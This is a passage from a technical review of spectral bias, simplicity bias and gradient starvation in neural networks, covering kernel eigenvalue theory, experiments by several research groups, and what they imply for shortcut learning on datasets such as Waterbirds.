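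Cao and colleagues calculate that the eigenvalues fall roughly as 1/k^d when the degree k is much larger than the number of input coordinates, d. For an ordinary sphere, d = 3, so training time should grow roughly as k³. Basri and colleagues measured exponents between 2.74 and 3.13.

Images have far more coordinates than that, so the opposite case, where d is much larger than k, is more relevant to them. Yang and Salman proved that the eigenvalue for degree k is then of order 1/d^k, so each extra degree divides it by about d. With 1,000 coordinates, quadratic functions would take on the order of 1,000 times as long to learn as linear ones, and cubic functions a million times as long, apart from constants that depend on the network. Spectral bias is therefore closest to simplicity bias in high dimensions, where a preference for low frequencies is largely a preference for linear functions over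 nonlinear ones.

Yang and Salman worked mainly with inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, with every combination equally likely. The eigenfunctions are then products of coordinates, and each eigenvalue depends only on how many coordinates the product contains. A majority vote of three inputs, for instance, is

½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)

It has three linear parts and one cubic part. A network that has learned only the linear parts gets the sign right in all eight cases.

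In the XOR rule, by contrast, the label is the product −x₁x₂. On evenly spread data, a third coordinate has a larger eigenvalue than this product if the kernel gives linear functions a larger share, as it usually does in high dimensions. This suggests why a linear shortcut would be learned before an XOR core feature, as in the task that LaBonte and Muthukumar studied. However, the theorem does not strictly apply to that task, because a shortcut correlated with the label makes some combinations of coordinates more common than others.

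The number of possible patterns also rises steeply with degree. With d input coordinates, there are roughly d^k/k! independent patterns of degree k. Yang and Salman give the example of 576 coordinates, which allow about 5 × 10¹¹ patterns of degree 5. ImageNet has about 15 million images. A training set of that size cannot determine how much of each pattern the target contains, so something other than the data has to determine the rest of the function.

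### Low frequency as a special case

The eigenvalues usually fall as frequency rises, but the derivation doesn't require this. Basri and colleagues found an exception in networks whose units add no constant to their weighted inputs. In a two-layer ReLU network without these constants, the eigenvalues of the odd frequencies from 3 upwards are zero, so the network can learn cos(4α) but not the lower-frequency cos(3α). In their experiments, training on the odd frequencies made no significant progress. When they instead fixed the first layer and solved for the second, a network with 2,000 hidden units fit 51 points from cos(3α), but it did so by combining even frequencies and was badly wrong between the points. Adding constant terms removed the problem.

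Changing how a network receives its input can reverse the usual order altogether. Wang, Wang and Perdikaris (2020), in *On the eigenvector bias of Fourier feature networks*, studied networks that replace an input x by many pairs of values, cos(bx) and sin(bx), before the first ordinary layer. They draw each b at random from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With a single b and a linear layer on top, the kernel is

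cos(bx) cos(bx′) + sin(bx) sin(bx′) = cos(b(x − x′))

The only eigenfunctions with non-zero eigenvalues are then waves whose frequency is set by b. With many values of b and a deeper network, a larger σ still moves the top eigenvectors to higher frequencies.

Wang, Wang and Perdikaris trained two such networks on 100 points from sin(2πx) + sin(20πx). The network with σ = 1 learned the slow wave first, while the one with σ = 10 learned the fast wave first and its error fell much sooner. They concluded that spectral bias is really an "eigenvector bias", meaning that networks first learn the components with large eigenvalues, which for standard networks are the low frequencies. The experiment supports this well because both networks had the same target and general design.

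Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, make a similar argument about the data. They study very wide and very deep networks with smooth activations such as sine and tanh, with initial weights scaled so that differences between inputs survive through all the layers. In this limit, the NTK is proportional to the correlation between the network's internal responses to two inputs. For inputs that are not too large, this correlation is close to the correlation between the inputs themselves.

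The top eigenvectors are then the dataset's principal modes, the patterns across examples that account for most of the variation in the inputs. Combette and colleagues therefore describe spectral bias as a bias towards these modes. In their example, an encoding like the one above draws its frequencies from around a central value μ. If μ is zero, the eigenvalues are largest at low frequencies. Otherwise they are largest near μ, so the network should learn frequencies near μ before lower ones. In sine and tanh networks of finite size, the kernel matched the correlations as predicted, especially when the initial weight matrices were orthogonal and so preserved the angles between each layer's inputs.

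This also clarifies the earlier dispute over whether the preference for low frequencies comes from the architecture or from gradient descent. Gradient descent learns patterns with large eigenvalues faster, but the architecture, initial weights and data determine which patterns those are. Yang and Salman proved only a weak general rule: among even degrees, and separately among odd degrees, the eigenvalue never rises with the degree, though it can stay level. In a 32-layer network they studied, with large initial weights and the S-shaped activation erf, the kernel that governs training of the last layer gives every odd degree the same eigenvalue. Training that layer alone would therefore not favor simpler functions among the odd degrees. A network like this also computes something close to random noise before training, which agrees with what Teney and colleagues saw in deep tanh networks.

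The bias toward low frequencies also depends on which layers are trained. The NTK is a sum of contributions from each layer, and Dandi and Jacot found that in a two-layer network the first layer's contribution gives relatively more weight to high degrees. When the two contributions are written as power series in the similarity between inputs, the first layer's coefficient for degree k is k² times the second layer's. Consistent with this, Yang and Salman found in experiments that networks generally learned complicated polynomials better when all the layers were trained than when only the last one was.

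### Order of learning and choice of final function

A slower part of the target is still learned eventually if its eigenvalue is positive, because exp(−ηλt) then goes to zero. The order of learning therefore affects the final network only if training stops early. Basri and colleagues illustrate this by training a convolutional network on handwritten digits with half the labels randomly changed. Its accuracy on correctly labelled test images first rose sharply, then fell as the network memorised the wrong labels.

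Eigenvalues also affect something that further training does not undo, namely the network's output between the training inputs. Take 11 evenly spaced points on a circle and label them with cos(α). At these points cos(10α) has exactly the same values, so any mixture

a cos(α) + (1 − a) cos(10α)

fits the data perfectly. Suppose a network can produce only these two waves, with eigenvalues of 1 and 1/100, and starts from an output of zero. By the equation for df(x)/dt, each wave grows in proportion to its eigenvalue until the two add up to the labels. Frequency 1 ends up with 100/101 of the total, or about 99%, and frequency 10 with about 1%. Training then stops because there is no error left, so the mixture stays as it is. The network does not learn one wave before the other here, because on the training points they are the same pattern.

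The general rule, as Ghosh and colleagues describe it, is that lazy training ends at the function with the smallest kernel norm among all those that fit the data:

norm² = Σₖ cₖ²/λₖ

Here cₖ is the amount of eigenfunction k in the function. An eigenfunction with a small eigenvalue adds a lot to the norm, so the final function contains little of it unless fitting the data requires more. In the example above, the squared norm is 1 for pure frequency 1 and 100 for pure frequency 10. The 99-to-1 mixture has a squared norm of 0.99, slightly less than that of pure frequency 1.

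The rule assumes that the network's output starts near zero. Otherwise, training adds the smallest-norm correction to the network's initial function. This may be why the networks that Xu, Zhang and Xiao initialized with large weights kept much of their initial fluctuation between the training points.

Trained networks show this effect. Basri and colleagues trained a deep network on a curve with a stretch of data missing, and it filled the gap with a low-frequency wave instead of a more direct connection. Wang and colleagues saw the opposite with a Fourier-feature network. With σ = 10 and only 20 points from a slowly varying curve, the network fit every point but oscillated rapidly between them.

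Ghosh and colleagues used this preference to reconstruct functions that describe how quantities at different points in a physical system are related. They gave small networks a symmetry equation, the function's behaviour near one end of its range and its value at a single point. Infinitely many functions meet these conditions, but the networks repeatedly came within a few percent of the physically correct one. ReLU networks did worse than those with smooth activations. The results show a consistent preference for smooth solutions, but they do not prove that the networks minimised a kernel norm, because the networks were small and trained with Adam.

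For shortcuts, the function that training ends with matters more than the order of learning. If the shortcut and the core feature agree on every training example, the training data cannot separate them, just as the 11 points could not separate the two waves. A fixed kernel will then learn a mixture that gives more weight to the one with the larger eigenvalue.

On Waterbirds, a rule based only on the background no longer fits the training data, because the minority images contradict it. Two kinds of function still fit, one based on the bird and one based on the background with a separate exception for each of the 240 minority images. If the bird rule consists mostly of patterns with small eigenvalues, its norm could be larger than that of the background rule plus all its exceptions. Lazy training would then end closer to the background rule with exceptions, even though the bird rule predicts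 better.

This would explain why a network memorises the exceptions, but it remains a conjecture for Waterbirds. Isolated exceptions also have large norms, and whether the combined norm of 240 of them exceeds that of the bird rule depends on the kernel. We can't determine which is larger for photographs from the calculations for circles and spheres.

### How far real networks follow the theory

The proofs require extremely wide networks. In the theorem that Basri and colleagues build on, the required width grows at least as fast as the seventh power of the number of training examples. For the 1,001 points in their experiments, that is about 10²¹ units, ignoring the bound's other factors. Their two-layer networks had 4,000 units and their deep ones had 256 per layer. These networks still followed the predicted rates, so the width requirement may be due more to the method of proof than to how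 networks behave.

Yang and Salman also tested the prediction that the largest eigenvalue determines the highest learning rate at which training remains stable. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the prediction was highly accurate when they trained only the last layer. When they trained all the layers, the predicted limit still correlated strongly with the measured one but was usually too low.

The assumption of a fixed kernel is a more serious limitation for explaining shortcuts. As a network learns to detect birds, its gradients change and so does its kernel, so a pattern that had a small eigenvalue at first may have a large one later. Even in one of the small experiments by Wang and colleagues, with σ = 1, the kernel's eigenvalues grew during training. Most Waterbirds experiments also start from a network already trained on other photographs, so its initial kernel reflects that training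 and may differ greatly from the kernel of a network with random weights.

The theory also relies on squared loss, while default training uses cross-entropy. This may not matter much for the order of learning. Basri and colleagues trained a deep network with cross-entropy on two classes that alternated around a circle, and training time grew as k^2.34, fairly close to the quadratic rule. The theory's prediction of the final function is less secure. Training with squared loss stops when each output equals its label, but with cross-entropy the outputs can keep growing, so the weights may eventually move too far for the kernel to stay fixed. The smallest-norm rule for exact fits therefore does not carry over directly.

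### A tie between linear features

When the data are spread evenly over a sphere and the kernel depends only on angles, all linear functions have the same eigenvalue by symmetry. Suppose the core feature is the first coordinate and the shortcut is the second. A rotation can turn one into the other without changing the data distribution or the kernel, so the two features must have the same eigenvalue. The same is true for any two single coordinates when the inputs are all combinations of +1 and −1.

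In this setting, nothing makes a network learn one of the two features before the other. Linear functions of the same overall size have the same kernel norm whatever their direction, so frequency alone cannot rank two linear features.

Real data are not spread evenly. Cao and colleagues trained networks on three uneven distributions of ten-dimensional inputs, with targets that combined functions of degree 1, 2 and 4. The networks still learned the lower degrees faster. But each target had only one linear part, so the experiments do not test whether different linear functions are still learned at the same rate.

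They generally would not, according to the argument of Combette and colleagues. If the inputs vary more along one direction than another, the two directions are no longer interchangeable, and the one with more variation tends to have the larger eigenvalue. When the data fall into clusters, a shortcut can be one of the top eigenfunctions.

A larger eigenvalue does not necessarily make a model keep using the shortcut. In the two-coordinate task from Nagarajan and colleagues, a linear model trained with squared loss might use the shortcut early in training if the data are more spread out in that direction. But because the core coordinate equals the label, the only linear function that fits the labels at all four corners of the rectangle exactly has a weight of 1 on the core coordinate and 0 on the shortcut. Training converges to that function however large the shortcut's eigenvalue is. If a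 linear model trained with cross-entropy still relies on the shortcut after long training, the squared-loss theory cannot explain it.

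## Linear features crowd out nonlinear ones (2019–2024)

When inputs have many coordinates, a preference for low frequencies is mostly a preference for linear functions. From 2019 onwards, several groups studied that preference directly, without relying on frequencies or a fixed kernel. Initially it seemed beneficial, because learning simple functions first might explain why large networks usually do well on new examples even though they can memorise their training data.

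### Networks that start out linear

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of a network's success a linear classifier could account for. They used mutual information, written I, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let F be the network's prediction, L the linear classifier's prediction and Y the label. Their measure is

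μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

The first term is the information the network's prediction gives about the label, and the second is the information it adds once L is known. If the second term is zero, μ equals I(F; Y) and the linear classifier accounts for all of the network's performance.

They trained standard networks with cross-entropy on two-class tasks made from handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Early in training, the linear classifier accounted for almost all of the network's performance, until the network performed about as well as the linear classifier. At that point, on a task that split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's performance. A classifier with the same accuracy but random errors would have accounted for only 31%. These results show that some linear classifier agreed closely with the network's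 predictions on real images, but not that the network's decision boundary was linear.

The network later improved on the linear classifier, but μ stayed level even when training continued until the network fit every training example. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that this can happen in a toy case. The first coordinate of each input equals the label in most examples and its opposite in a fraction p of them. Each input also has a 1 in one extra coordinate, picked at random from so many that training examples rarely share one. A linear model trained with squared loss fits every training example, because it can memorise the exceptions through their extra coordinates. Its accuracy on new examples still approaches 1 − p, because it has learned nothing about their extra coordinates and predicts from the first coordinate.

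In that toy case, 1 − p is the best possible accuracy, so keeping the simple rule does no harm. If the first coordinate were the background of a Waterbirds photograph, however, the same behaviour would be shortcut learning.

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, explained where the linear phase comes from. For a fully connected network, the initial neural tangent kernel depends on the lengths of two inputs and on their dot product. If the inputs have many coordinates that vary more or less independently, they all have similar lengths, and any two of them are nearly at right angles. The scaled dot product u = x · x′/d is then around 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. The kernel can be expanded as

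h(u) ≈ h(0) + h′(0)u + ½h″(0)u²

With 10,000 coordinates, u is about 0.01 and u² about 0.0001. Dropping the terms in u² and higher leaves a constant plus a multiple of x · x′, which is the kernel of a linear model. The dropped terms can add up over many pairs of inputs, so most of the proof is about showing that their combined effect stays small.

The resulting theorem covers two-layer networks trained with squared loss. For a number of steps proportional to d log d, the network's outputs stay close to those of a linear model trained alongside it. (When the second layer is also trained, this model has an extra term for the length of the input.) If the data vary enough in every direction, the linear model gets close to its optimum in that time. The network can become nonlinear afterwards. The theorem requires a width only slightly greater than d, far less than the proofs about fixed kernels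 require.

In an experiment with 50 input coordinates, the network and the linear model had indistinguishable losses for about 1,000 steps. After that, only the network kept improving. Hu and colleagues saw the same pattern in deeper networks that learned to tell cats from horses in downsized CIFAR-10 images.

If a shortcut is linear and the core feature is not, a network in this phase can use only the shortcut. This explains only why the network learns the shortcut first.

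### Counting the pieces of a boundary

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, argued that the preference for simple features can last to the end of training and be harmful. Because earlier work had left "simple" vague, they defined a feature's complexity as the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy available from that feature alone. This measure depends only on the data, not on the order in which networks learn.

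Shah and colleagues built datasets from one-dimensional blocks. In a linear block, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold at 0 separates them. In a slab block, the two labels alternate along the line, so five slabs need four thresholds and seven need six. Each input coordinate is one block, and the blocks are independent given the label. Each block alone predicts the label perfectly. The standard version has 50 coordinates, for example one linear block and 49 five-slab blocks. Shah and colleagues also rotated the data at random so that no feature lined up with a single input coordinate.

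Slabs are a hard kind of complex feature because their positions have the same average for both labels, and so no linear correlation with the label. In the five- and seven-slab blocks, the spread is also equal. A network in its linear phase learns almost nothing from them. Features of real objects seldom differ so little between labels, which is one reason to be careful about applying the more extreme results to them.

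In a more natural example, Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. Every image in one class showed a zero above a car, and every image in the other showed a one above a truck. Either half is enough to classify the image, but the digits are much easier to tell apart.

To find out which feature a trained network used, they took one feature at a time and replaced its value in each test example with the value from another example drawn at random. This keeps the feature's overall distribution but breaks its link with the label. Performance falls to chance if the network depends on the feature and doesn't change if the network ignores it. They measured performance by how well the outputs ranked positive examples above negative ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

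| Simplest feature | Other features | Score after scrambling the simplest | Score after scrambling all the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear block | Five-slab blocks | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| Five-slab block | Seven-slab blocks | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Handwritten digit | CIFAR-10 photograph | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The first two rows cover fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and the third covers four standard image classifiers. The networks used only the simplest feature. When Shah and colleagues scrambled all the other features, even the sizes of the networks' outputs hardly changed, so a network remained about as confident when dozens of features contradicted its answer. Neither feature in the second row is linear, but the networks still preferred the simpler one, which a theory about linear functions alone does not predict.

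Even with 249 complex features and only one linear feature, a network with 2,000 hidden units relied entirely on the linear one. Networks could still learn the information they had ignored. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear block, the same kinds of network learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 half of the stacked images alone, a GoogLeNet classifier reached 95.4%.

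They also varied the training procedure. Switching from stochastic gradient descent to Adam or RMSProp, which both adapt the step size for each weight, changed nothing, and neither did other activation functions, dropout, or initial weights ten times larger or smaller. Starting from a network that already classified by its slabs helped somewhat. When they continued training it on data that included a linear block, it kept part of its reliance on slabs but also began using the linear block. When they first mixed its weights half and half with random ones, it switched to the linear block completely. Prior training on the harder feature may therefore partly protect a network, which is relevant to Waterbirds because most experiments there start from pretrained networks.

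### How long the preference lasts

Shah and colleagues trained each of these networks until its loss fell below 0.01, or for at most 500 passes through the data. The networks had therefore essentially converged, but they still had not learned to use the slabs. The early linear phase does not explain why this delay lasted through training.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, found a similar persistence. They trained a ResNet-18 on stacked images from all ten classes of digits and photographs, then tested its last-layer features on images whose digit could come from any class. Accuracy was poor, and the reliance on digits grew stronger late in training. They also proved that, on XOR data, a wide network with small initial weights at first behaves like one with only four hidden units, and still does at the end of training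 if the four-unit network converges. So even when a network has to be nonlinear, it may use very few of the nonlinear features available to it.

The networks that Shah and colleagues trained also had small margins, where a margin is the distance from an example to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. In the linear block, the closest examples are only 0.1 from the threshold. A classifier that combined all d features would have a margin that grows like √d, because an attacker would have to shift many features at once to change its answer. When Shah and colleagues computed a single small perturbation that fooled a network on most inputs, 99.6% of it fell on the linear coordinate. For the stacked images, 99.3% fell on the digit. These small margins are hard to reconcile with the theory that gradient descent tends towards large ones.

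Two standard remedies failed. Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately perturbed inputs, made networks more robust, but they still did not use the complex features. Averaging several separately trained networks did not help when the data had one simplest feature, because all of them had learned it and made the same mistakes.

### A theorem about the first few steps

Shah and colleagues also proved that a network can develop this preference. Their theorem uses a simplified dataset in which the first coordinate equals the label y. The second is a three-slab feature, which is 0 when y = −1 and +1 or −1 with equal probability when y = +1. The remaining coordinates are random noise.

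The network has one hidden layer of k ReLU units. Each unit has a fixed output weight v of +1/√k or −1/√k, and training changes only its input weights. The loss is the hinge loss,

loss = max(0, 1 − y f(x))

which falls steadily as y f(x) rises and is exactly zero from 1 upwards. While y f(x) is below 1 for every example, all examples pull equally hard. Each step then changes a unit's input weights by ηv times the average of y · x, counting only the examples on which the unit is active (that is, has a positive input) and counting the rest as zero.

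For the linear coordinate, y · x₁ is always 1. A unit is active on about half of the examples, so its weight changes by about ηv/2 at every step, always in the same direction. For the slab coordinate, the average is

¼ [P(active | x₂ = +1) − P(active | x₂ = −1)]

Here P(active | x₂ = +1) is the chance that the unit is active on a positive example whose slab coordinate is +1. The unit's starting weight on x₂ is too small to have much effect on whether it is active, so the two probabilities almost cancel. Gradient descent therefore barely strengthens the response to the slab feature until some units already respond to it.

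After about 4/η steps, y f(x) approaches 1. By then each unit's weight on the linear coordinate is about 2/√k in size, roughly √d times its weight on the slab coordinate, ignoring logarithmic factors. The network's error on new examples is close to zero, although it makes almost no use of the slab.

The theorem applies only with small initial weights, more than about d² training examples and a fresh batch at every step. It covers only a constant number of steps in a single pass through the data. The proof stops just before the hinge loss reaches zero, after which training would change the weights little. Default training with cross-entropy would continue past that point. The theorem does not cover this later stage, so the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

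### When the simpler feature predicts worse

If two features both predict the label perfectly, a model can ignore one without losing accuracy on data like the training data. Shah and colleagues therefore made the linear feature less predictive by drawing its value at random between −0.1 and 0.1 for 10% of the examples, regardless of label. A threshold at 0 classifies half of those examples correctly, so the linear feature alone can reach at most 95% accuracy. The other 49 coordinates were seven-slab features that each predicted the label perfectly.

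The researchers searched 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay for each of six network sizes, trained for up to 10 million steps and kept the networks that did best on validation data. Test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%. Without the linear coordinate, the same networks reached about 100%, so adding that feature had reduced their accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that simplicity bias is what makes networks generalise well.

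The linear feature alone gets about 2,000 of the 40,000 training examples wrong, but training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%. The networks had therefore fit most of these exceptions, without learning a rule that worked on new ones. Something similar happens on Waterbirds, although there the background of a landbird on a lake strongly indicates the wrong class, while the exceptions here lie close to the threshold, where the linear feature gives only a weak signal.

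Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested the trade-off with two imperfect features. Their inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones. The first half contained a feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the second half contained one that required computing an XOR. The XOR feature matched the label 90% of the time, while the linear feature's reliability ranged from 50% to 100% across experiments. A five-layer network trained with cross-entropy used the XOR feature when the linear one was unreliable, which shows that it could learn the XOR feature from the 256 training examples. When the linear feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more, even though the XOR feature was more accurate.

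This was a mistake even judged by the training data. When the two features disagree and their errors are independent, the best possible classifier always follows the more reliable one, as in the coloured-digit example.

Hermann and Lampinen also found a way to predict, before training, which feature a network would prefer. They passed images with ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours through untrained image networks, then trained a linear classifier to identify each property from the networks' internal activations. Colour was the easiest to identify, followed by shape and then texture. Next they trained networks on labels that two properties predicted equally well. These networks represented colour more clearly than shape, and shape more clearly than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. Unlike a count of linear pieces, this measure of ease depends on the architecture as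 well as the data.

However, an easier feature does not always push out a better one. When one visual property predicted the label perfectly and another matched it at most 90% of the time, trained networks always represented the perfect predictor at least as clearly as before training, and usually more clearly. Features that played little part in the classification also often remained partly readable from the activations, so it may be possible to recover them later.

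### A few directions out of thousands

All these experiments rely on features that the researchers built in. With ordinary photographs, nobody has a list of features to scramble. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, got around this by defining the bias in terms of directions in the input space. Let P be a projection that keeps only a few directions of the input, and let P⊥ keep everything else. A model f has the bias if

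f(Px + P⊥x′) ≈ f(x)

for any two inputs x and x′, and if a second model trained only on P⊥x is still accurate. In other words, the model bases its output on a few directions even though the rest contain enough information to do the job.

They proved that this happens in a broad class of datasets, where the coordinates are independent given the label, one coordinate separates the classes linearly, and at least one other separates them nonlinearly. The theorem assumes a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width, cross-entropy loss, tiny training steps and a starting point from which the hidden units can change substantially. If training converges and some further technical conditions hold, the final network depends only on the coordinate that separates the classes linearly. Unlike the theorem by Shah and colleagues, this one describes the network at the end of training.

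The linear solution has the largest margin in the sense that matters for the proof, which is the value of y f(x) on the worst example relative to the size of the weights. The theorem also requires the linear coordinate to separate the classes by at least 2, while a gap between the classes on the other coordinates can be no wider than 1. Morwani and colleagues proved a similar result for networks whose kernel stays fixed, on a narrower dataset where the linear coordinate has to be at least seven times as large as the others. The proofs therefore depend on the simple feature also being larger.

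They then looked for the bias in Waterbirds. They ran the photographs through a pretrained ResNet-50, which turns each one into a vector of 2,048 numbers, and trained a small network with 100 hidden units on those vectors. It classified 91.9% of images correctly. When they replaced all but three directions of each vector with those of another image, accuracy was 91.5%. When they replaced only those three directions, it fell to 62.5%. A second network, trained without the three directions, was still highly accurate and made noticeably different mistakes.

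The small network thus ignored nearly everything that the ResNet-50 supplied. The test does not show whether the three directions encode the background, the bird or a mixture. It measures how few directions the network relies on, and relying on few directions is a shortcut only if they are the wrong ones.

### Using the early phase to find shortcuts

If networks learn shortcuts early, their early outputs should reveal which examples contain them. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, worked this out for a two-layer network with squared loss, using the linear phase that Hu and colleagues had described. In their model, each input is the sum of a core vector, a shortcut vector and noise. At first, the contribution of each vector to the output grows in proportion to

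core: ‖v_c‖² × n_c/n

shortcut: ‖v_s‖² × (n_cs − n_c′s)/n

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the vector v, n is the number of training examples and n_c is the number in class c. The shortcut occurs in n_cs examples of that class and in n_c′s examples of the other class.

Given the group sizes in Waterbirds, the water vector (the shortcut) would need to be only about 13% longer than the bird vector to contribute more. For waterbirds, the core fraction is 1,113/4,795, or 0.232, and the fraction for water is (1,057 − 184)/4,795, or 0.182. This is an illustration and not an estimate for the actual dataset, because real photographs are not simple sums of vectors.

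When the shortcut's contribution is large, the network's outputs for majority examples move quickly towards the correct label, while its outputs for minority examples lag behind or move the wrong way. Yang and colleagues use this difference in a method called SPARE, which groups each class's training examples by the network's output after the first few passes, then samples the smaller groups more often for the rest of training. This can work without background labels, but it depends on the network learning the shortcut first.

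### Ties in simplicity

Nearly all of the evidence for simplicity bias compares a simpler feature with a more complex one: a linear block with slabs, digits with photographs, or a linear feature with XOR. None of the experiments compares a perfectly reliable linear core feature with a less reliable linear shortcut. Both would have a one-piece boundary under Shah and colleagues' definition of simplicity, so that definition gives no reason to expect a network to prefer either.

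Networks trained on data made up entirely of five-slab features, all equally simple and equally predictive, relied on different slabs depending on their random initial weights. If simplicity had been the only influence on a choice between two linear features, one would expect similar variation, or a preference for the more accurate feature.

The analysis by Yang and colleagues comes closest to such a case, because its core feature and shortcut are both linear directions. They proved that if the shortcut has much less noise relative to its length than the core feature, the network's output on majority examples depends almost entirely on the shortcut by the end of the linear phase. They call the less noisy feature "simpler", but noise is a different property from the number of pieces in a boundary. The proof covers only early training with squared loss.

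## How an easy feature can stop a harder one from being learned (2020–2026)

From 2020, several groups tried to explain why a network that learns a shortcut first often fails to replace it with the core feature later. Much of their work builds on the fact that, under cross-entropy loss, an example has almost no further effect on training once the model classifies it correctly and confidently. If the shortcut alone is enough to classify most examples this way, little gradient remains for learning anything else.

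### How confident examples drop out of training

With the loss log(1 + e^(−m)), a small increase in an example's margin m lowers its loss at the rate

pull = 1 / (1 + e^m)

The pull is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. The gradient for a weight is the sum, over all the examples, of the pull times the rate at which that weight changes the example's margin. Other things being equal, an example with a margin of 5 therefore moves the weights about 1/75 as much as it did at a margin of 0.

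How much a training example changes the model's weights depends on its total margin, whichever feature produced it. Once the model has reached a margin of 5 on a photograph of a gull by using the water in the background, that photograph contributes almost nothing to learning what gulls look like. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) based a theory of shortcut learning on this effect.

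Nothing similar happens in the squared-loss theory with a fixed kernel, where the error along each kernel eigenvector shrinks at its own rate regardless of the others. Squared loss and cross-entropy can also behave differently outside that theory. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026), a group of unusual training inputs kept large errors under squared loss and so continued to influence the weights. Under cross-entropy, a group's gradient collapses once the network classifies its members confidently.

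Pezeshki and colleagues illustrated starvation with two crescent-shaped groups of points in the plane. When the crescents overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, a ReLU network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When a small shift opened a gap of 0.1 between them, the network separated the groups by the horizontal coordinate alone, with a boundary that ran very close to the points. The network still did not learn the curved boundary with longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation or Adam.

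### What the starvation theorem covers

The theory assumes two classes and a network wide enough for its kernel to stay fixed. The loss is cross-entropy plus weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights:

Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) + (β/2)‖w‖²

Without the penalty, the weights could keep growing for ever on separable data. With it, training has a definite end point. If aᵢ is the pull of example i at that point, and outputs and weights are measured from their starting values, the margins satisfy

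mᵢ = (1/β) Σⱼ yᵢyⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) aⱼ

Each example's margin therefore depends on how much all similar examples contribute to the gradient. If a strong feature raises the margins of many examples, their contributions to the gradient shrink, and those examples add less to the margins that other features could have produced.

Pezeshki and colleagues defined features by multiplying each example's gradient g(xᵢ) by its label and applying a singular value decomposition, which splits a table of numbers into perpendicular patterns of different sizes. Each pattern is a feature, its size (the singular value s) is the feature's strength, and the amount of the pattern in the final margins is the network's response to it. They define feature 1 as starving feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 lowers the final response to feature 2. They proved that this happens when feature 1 is the stronger of two features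 and each example consists mostly of one feature with a little of the other.

The effect can be modest. One illustration by Şirin and colleagues has two examples, with more mixing than the theorem allows. Solving its equations with β = 1 shows that raising the strength of feature 1 from 2 to 6 increases the response to it from 1.5 to 3.6 and reduces the response to feature 2 from 0.21 to 0.16, a loss of about a quarter. Şirin and colleagues also point out that the theorem does not explicitly show gradients fading during training, because it compares only end points.

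Later work sometimes uses the term more loosely. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) applies it to transformers, the networks behind most language models. It argues that the loss curves much more steeply along directions related to syntax than along those related to meaning, so syntax dominates each gradient step. But in the paper's simplified loss, progress on syntax does not weaken the gradient for meaning. Meaning is slow to learn for the same reason as any other pattern with a small eigenvalue.

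### A penalty on confident outputs

Pezeshki and colleagues derived a remedy from their equations. They replaced the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the squared outputs:

Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) + (β/2) Σᵢ f(xᵢ)²

Since the label is +1 or −1, f(x)² equals m². Setting the derivative for one example to zero gives

1 / (1 + e^m) = βm

This equation includes neither the other examples nor the strength of any feature. The strengths cancel because the new penalty is larger for stronger features, in proportion to s², which exactly offsets their advantage. For β = 0.01, every example ends up with a margin of about 3.4. Beyond that, the penalty reduces the margin more strongly than the example's own loss increases it. Becoming more confident in a feature the network has already learned therefore does little to reduce the total loss, but learning a new feature can still reduce it.

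The method is called spectral decoupling. "Spectral" refers to the spectrum of singular values, not Fourier frequency. A network trained this way could still prefer smooth functions.

The penalty raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% on coloured digits whose colours agreed with the wrong class at test time, though the researchers tuned its settings with access to test data. The network trained with the penalty still learned the colour. On blank coloured images, it followed the colour as often as the network trained without the penalty, but it was much less confident. It had also learned the digits' shapes, which usually outweighed the colour when both were present.

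The derivation determines only the margins on the training examples. A network could give a landbird on water a margin of 3.4 by recognising the bird or by memorising the photograph, and the penalty alone does not favour either. By fixing the margins, spectral decoupling makes cross-entropy behave more like squared loss, which has a fixed target for every output. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that the robustness others have reported for models trained with squared loss comes from a lack of gradient starvation.

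### Suppression in the XOR task

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved a much stronger form of suppression without assuming a fixed kernel. In their task, the core feature is the XOR of two coordinates, and the shortcut is a third coordinate that disagrees with the label in a fraction q of the examples. The remaining d − 3 coordinates are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and small random starting weights. Both layers are trained with cross-entropy loss, using a fresh batch at every step.

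Training has three phases. In the first, very short phase, each unit's weight on the shortcut coordinate takes the same sign as its output weight. Units that raise the output then respond to a shortcut value of +1, and units that lower it respond to −1.

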